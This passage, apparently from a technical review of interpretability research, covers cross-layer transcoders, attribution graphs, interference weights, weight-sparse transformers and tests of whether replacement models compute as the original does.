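The scores appear beside example graphs for one prompt and the path lengths beside graphs for another, so each may describe a single prompt rather than an average. On a larger set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

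A rough calculation (not from the paper) suggests that the replacement scores differ mainly because the path lengths differ. If a share c of the influence remains after each step back from the output, about cⁿ remains after n steps. With the figures in the table, 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. These are close to the reported scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but this may be partly luck because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

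The two methods thus account for almost the same share of each step, and the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because it has fewer steps. This is an improvement only if the original model takes the same shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model in which the transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones.

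No score measures whether a person ends up understanding the model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several prompts where the method failed. One disguised a request for malware with scrambled words and capital letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the refusal latents were active.

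Another was a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a latent that marks text following "(b)", but not how the model identified B as the correct option. This selection seems to happen through attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

Feature splitting also makes it hard to compare graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to have even more specific latents, so a mechanism the model uses on many prompts can look different in each graph.

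### The narrow stream inside the wide network

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the neurons of the wider network should have connections that hold for every prompt. The fixed weights between latents are the obvious candidates. In a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from an earlier latent to a later one is the dot product of the later latent's encoder vector and the sum of the vectors that the earlier latent writes before the later latent's layer.

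Many of these weights are meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many led to latents with no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so their vectors overlap, and two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

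To see how common this was, the researchers checked which pairs of latents were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together. Some of these connections might matter on other text.

The researchers tried adjusting each weight by how often and how strongly its two latents were active together. The game latent's connections then made much more sense, but the adjusted weights depend heavily on the choice of text. They also miss cases where one latent keeps another from activating, since the two are rarely active together. Keeping the original weights but looking only at latents involved in two-digit addition worked better, and most of the connections were then interpretable.

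A replacement model differs from the interference-free network that Elhage and colleagues imagined. It gives each latent its own neuron, but the latents still connect through a residual stream that is no wider than before, so interference remains in the connections. The attention layers also remain those of the original model, so only the MLP layers have become wide and sparse.

### Open versions, images and proteins

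Anthropic did not release its training code, but other researchers can now build and study replacement models. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models with trained transcoders and lets users test the graphs by setting latents to chosen values. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations jointly replicated and extended the work, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents.

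*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues used it to train a transcoder with about a million latents for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. For this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than Anthropic's example figures, but the models and prompts differ, so we can't conclude that the transcoders are better. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

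In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches and adds a summary token that collects information about the whole picture. The transcoders explained between 85 and 95 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers.

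Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoders' estimates preserved CLIP's image classification accuracy mainly when the researchers replaced only later layers or only the summary token's outputs. For image patches, each layer's output depended mostly on latents from the same layer, while the summary token's outputs also depended on latents from many earlier layers. The benefit of letting latents contribute to later layers' outputs may therefore depend on the type of token as well as the model.

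*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* extends the approach to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and reports recovering 82 to 89 per cent of the original performance. The method therefore also works outside language. But success in several fields doesn't establish that the latents are the models' own features, because a wide enough network might imitate many models well.

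### Training a sparse network from the start

Transcoders limit how many latents are active at once, but they leave almost every latent connected to every later one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the connections instead. They train transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also make activations mildly sparse, so that about one in four is active at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

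Such a network is closer to the sparsely connected kind that the counting argument about weights does not rule out. Gao and colleagues found that widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

They measured interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit they could find that still performed each of 20 simple coding tasks, with all activations outside the circuit fixed at their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task.

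In one task, the network must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four components and the rest of the network.

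Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. The average should shrink as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This suggests they may use a similar mechanism, although a different mechanism could cause the same error.

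The circuits for more complex tasks are less clear, because a concept is often spread across several neurons that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may be too narrow, since their widths are in the thousands, while large SAEs have millions of latents. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

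Weight-sparse models take between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. A sparse model trained from scratch is also a separate network, so researchers have to link it to an existing dense model to learn anything about that model.

Gao and colleagues link the dense and sparse models with bridges. Before each attention and MLP layer, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. In effect, each bridge is an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together and keep the dense model fixed. The training loss penalizes changes to the dense model's predictions when the computation crosses between the models through a bridge.

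In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers, a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. This shifted the dense model's output in the intended direction, but the effect was weaker.

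These tests link individual, hand-picked signals. They show that the dense model has directions with the expected effects, but not that it combines them through the same circuit as the sparse model. Because training bridged models takes so much compute, Gao and colleagues suggest building them for narrow but important kinds of input, such as those involving deception or refusal. Such a model could explain behaviour on those inputs, but it would be too narrow for Elhage and colleagues' safety argument.

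## Do replacement models compute what the original computes?

A replacement model could produce the same outputs as the original by a different mechanism, just as two programs can sort the same lists correctly with different algorithms. Comparing outputs would not reveal the difference. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the replacement reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the original, and Shi and colleagues place it at the top of their six levels of claim. The literal reading requires mechanistic faithfulness, because if a transcoder computes a layer's output by a different mechanism, its latents are not the neurons of a network that the original simulates.

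Comparing the two models on unfamiliar inputs is a stricter test, but models that agree on every input can still compute their answers differently. Georg Lange, who worked on the toy model in which cross-layer transcoders rewrote multi-step computations, gives multiplication as an example. To multiply x by y, one model could add up y copies of x and another could use the method taught in school, and both could be right for all numbers.

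### Fitting a layer by another route

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated what changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so interpretable latents that reconstruct the activations are a valid description, even if an inconvenient one. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can have interpretable latents and a small error and still use the wrong mechanism, which may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Each transcoder replaces only one layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original, but Olah found a simple case where it still diverges.

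The original layer in this toy model computes the absolute value of each input entry, using the two neurons ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). Most entries of any one input are zero. A transcoder trained on this layer learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data, where it appeared 5 per cent of the time in one experiment. The transcoder developed a latent that responds to p and outputs p, although nothing in the original layer corresponds to this latent. The latents for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

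The sparsity penalty explains this, because p activates only the special latent instead of three latents. Olah found that such latents appear when the product of the penalty's strength and p's frequency is large enough.

A small calculation (not from the note) shows how the two mechanisms differ. Suppose the special latent equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its value to each of the first three outputs. On p the latent is 1, so the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the latent also falls to 0.9 and the output becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), whereas the original layer would give (0.9, 1, 1).

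At p, the transcoder has the same outputs as the original but different derivatives. A layer's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum with one term per active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights, so it reflects the mechanism. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. The cosine similarity between the two tables is 0.58.

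Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the difference between the Jacobians during training. Computing them in full would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by random vectors v and penalises the average of

|J_MLP v − J_T v|²,

where J_MLP is the Jacobian of the original layer and J_T that of the transcoder. In the toy model, this removed the special latent, although the latents for the first three entries were still slightly off.

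A transcoder could still match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism, because a latent with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute a large derivative while it is barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable. If ten neurons jointly represent a feature, the layer's Jacobian also contains weaker terms for everything else those neurons help to represent. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to give its claims low confidence.

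Sparse models trained from scratch can also yield misleading circuits. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on weight-sparse transformers, then gives several lines of evidence that the method for reducing a model to a small circuit produces unfaithful circuits.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Even a perfect match at every MLP layer would cover only part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed in their attribution graphs, so the graphs cannot show why the model attends where it does, or predict what happens when a changed prompt changes where it attends.

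This makes negative results hard to interpret. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in models that extract facts from a conversation, decide how to update a store of facts, and answer questions from it. In Qwen-3 0.6B, removing ten latents clearly affected the update decisions. Similar tests found no detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from them, yet the model answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly. The computation for these tasks could be in the attention patterns, or in more latents than the researchers removed. Mao and colleagues therefore claim "no detectable signal" only for the MLP pathway they traced.

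### Connections that come from overlap

A replacement model's connections can mislead even when its latents are right, because some weights between latents come only from overlapping directions in the residual stream. Researchers call these interference weights.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the effect by reinterpreting the 2022 toy model, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They read WᵀW as the table of weights between features. In the wide network, each feature would connect only to itself. With three feature directions 120 degrees apart, however, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and an interference weight of −½ to each of the other two.

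Real weights can be distinguished from interference using either of two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between each observed weight and the weight that the wide network would have. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it increases the model's loss.

Size distinguishes real weights from interference weights in this simple example, but not in general. Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the small network to imitate a wide layer with sparse connections of varying strength. Many of the real weights were no larger than the interference weights. The weights of the base64 latent in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model overlap in the same way. Testing each weight's effect on the loss would be more reliable, but ten million latents have about a hundred trillion possible connections to test.

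Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million weights that connect tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output tokens. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It also bypasses the transcoder, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

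Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The effect of a weight's removal on the predictions was a better guide to whether it was helpful. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the 70 per cent with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38.

The remaining network was still far from sparse. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights helped on average. Keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 per cent of the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. The model has too few parameters for that many weights to be independent, so they must share some structure that this list of connections doesn't show. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of units would give a sparser description.

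### Latents that copy neurons

One alternative to a replacement model is to analyze the original model's own neurons. They are part of the mechanism, so they can't misrepresent it the way a learned imitation can, but researchers had set them aside because so many are polysemantic. Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2026) applied the attribution methods developed for transcoders directly to neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the resulting circuits were in some settings as sparse and as faithful as circuits built from learned latents.

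Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the neurons, and found that many latents are close copies of neurons. They compared 13 open transcoders with the MLP layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models use gated neurons, whose output is the product of two numbers:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ)uᵢ.

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are dot products of the input with two weight vectors, and σ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The input direction that best produces a positive value is close to the sum of the two weight vectors, and the one that best produces a negative value is close to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

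They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. The term describes the latent, and doesn't imply that the neuron stands for one property of the input. The match is far too close to be chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, a random direction's best match among a layer's 20,480 signed neurons would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 (this estimate is not from the paper).

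Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of each dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as the others. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9 per cent of the latents in one transcoder but account for 64 per cent of activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they make up 37 per cent of latents and account for 83 per cent of activations. The result is weaker with a stricter threshold of 0.7 and averaging over the second half of each model. Their share of activations then ranges from 14 to 59 per cent and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in the first half.

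### Seeds, starting values and derivatives

To see which latents are reproducible, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors. Each transcoder allowed 64 active latents per token.

| Transcoder width | Recurring latents | Neuron-aligned latents | Latents that are both |
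|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At each of the five transcoder widths tested, between 89 and 94 per cent of the neuron-aligned latents recurred. Of the other latents, about 9 per cent recurred in the narrowest transcoder and about 1 per cent in the widest. The widest transcoder was about 30 times wider than the narrowest but had only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents, close to the number of signed neurons in the layer.

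In these transcoders, training turned the encoders of neuron-aligned latents almost completely away from their random starting directions. The encoders of the other latents kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, so random initialization partly determined what those latents became.

Both results depend on how the transcoder limits its active latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent is active when it exceeds its own learned threshold, rather than when it is among a fixed number of the strongest. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 latents recurred and only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 recurring latents matched no single neuron. The paper doesn't explain what they are. Most of the latents in use had also moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

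One test of mechanistic faithfulness, proposed by Olah, compares Jacobians. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of a published transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's own. The neuron-aligned latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In late layers, the same number of strongly active neurons usually matched the layer's Jacobian better than the transcoder did.

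Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This fits the concern that such latents take shortcuts the original model doesn't take, although the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Preserving predictions and finding concepts

A transcoder could still be the better replacement if it preserved the model's behaviour more accurately. To compare the two, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer on each token and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B it gave a larger squared error than always using the layer's average output. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, by KL divergence, than with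 transcoders, but the reconstruction of the layer's output was still much worse.

Adding further terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little to the model's predictions. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to preserve those predictions, while the Gemma transcoders were trained to reproduce the layer's output. Training SAEs to preserve predictions made them considerably better at it, so the transcoders might catch up with similar training.

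Transcoders did better on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and chose the latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated each latent or neuron contained its phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6 per cent of the latents and almost none of the neurons. The advantage varies widely between transcoders. In Qwen 3 4B, it was true for 21.7 per cent of the latents chosen from a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6 per cent of those from an ordinary one.

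On 113 broader classification tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and language, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single latent in every model tested. Such scores don't show that a neuron represents the property, because classifiers could also detect the two-word phrases very accurately from neurons even though none of those neurons responded mainly to the phrase.

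Neurons work well as units of analysis for addition, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents in three transcoders that matched these neurons, and removing those latents' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Transcoders can also provide latents for concepts that have no dedicated neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons but none specific to red, while the transcoder has latents for red that each combine two to four neurons.

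### Two ways to read the overlap

On one reading of these results, the useful part of the wider network is already present in the original model as its neurons. On this reading, a transcoder recovers those neurons and fills the rest of its dictionary with directions that improve the reconstruction but depend on the random initialization. The Jacobians and the small number of recurring latents in the first set of transcoders support this reading.

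On the other reading, the neuron-aligned latents are the common features, and the others are rarer features that training finds less reliably. This would fit the 2022 experiments, in which common or important features often had their own neurons while rarer ones shared them, and the results on artificial data, where most SAEs recovered the common features and missed nearly all the rest. The phrase latents and the 54,000 unexplained recurring latents also support this reading. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that differences in how often latents are active do not fully account for how far they move from their starting directions.

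The evidence for the neurons is also less direct than it seems. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so copying an active neuron is an easy way for a transcoder to reduce its error, even if that neuron is polysemantic. The copies will then recur from run to run. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as latents when judged only by their strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable across the full range.

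The Jacobian test also favours copies. Suppose ten equally strong neurons jointly compute a feature, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the feature's input and output directions (this example is not from the paper). If the neurons are otherwise unrelated, a latent with exactly the feature's directions has a similarity of about 0.13 to the layer's Jacobian. A copy of any one of the ten neurons scores about 0.32, although it captures only a tenth of the computation. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a latent that combines many neurons.

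### Tests that could separate them

The most direct way to test whether rarity stops some latents from recurring between runs would be to compare neuron-aligned latents with others that are active equally often, and to add training text in which the rare phrases are common. If rarity is the problem, the other latents should start to recur. If they still depend on the random start however many examples they receive, they are more likely to be artefacts.

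A researcher could test the recurring latents that match no neuron by intervening on the original layer's input. The transcoder predicts that moving the input along a latent's encoder direction will change the layer's output along that latent's decoder direction. The test should include inputs unlike the training data, and the latent should predict the change better than any small set of neurons does. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only derivatives and left faithfulness under interventions as an open question.

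Researchers could check whether a faithfulness test is fair by building an artificial layer in which some features have their own neurons and others share them. A good test would accept the correct latents for both kinds of feature, but the calculation above suggests that Jacobian similarity alone would not.

The 2022 definition of a feature, as a property that gets its own neuron in a large enough network, can be tested on wider models. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. For 20.1 per cent of the two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the model's best neuron for the phrase contained that phrase. This was true of none of the phrases in the smaller model. The two models differ in much besides width, so this is only weak evidence for the definition. Models that differed only in width would show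 whether the phrases with a latent in a narrow model are the ones that gain a neuron in a wider one.
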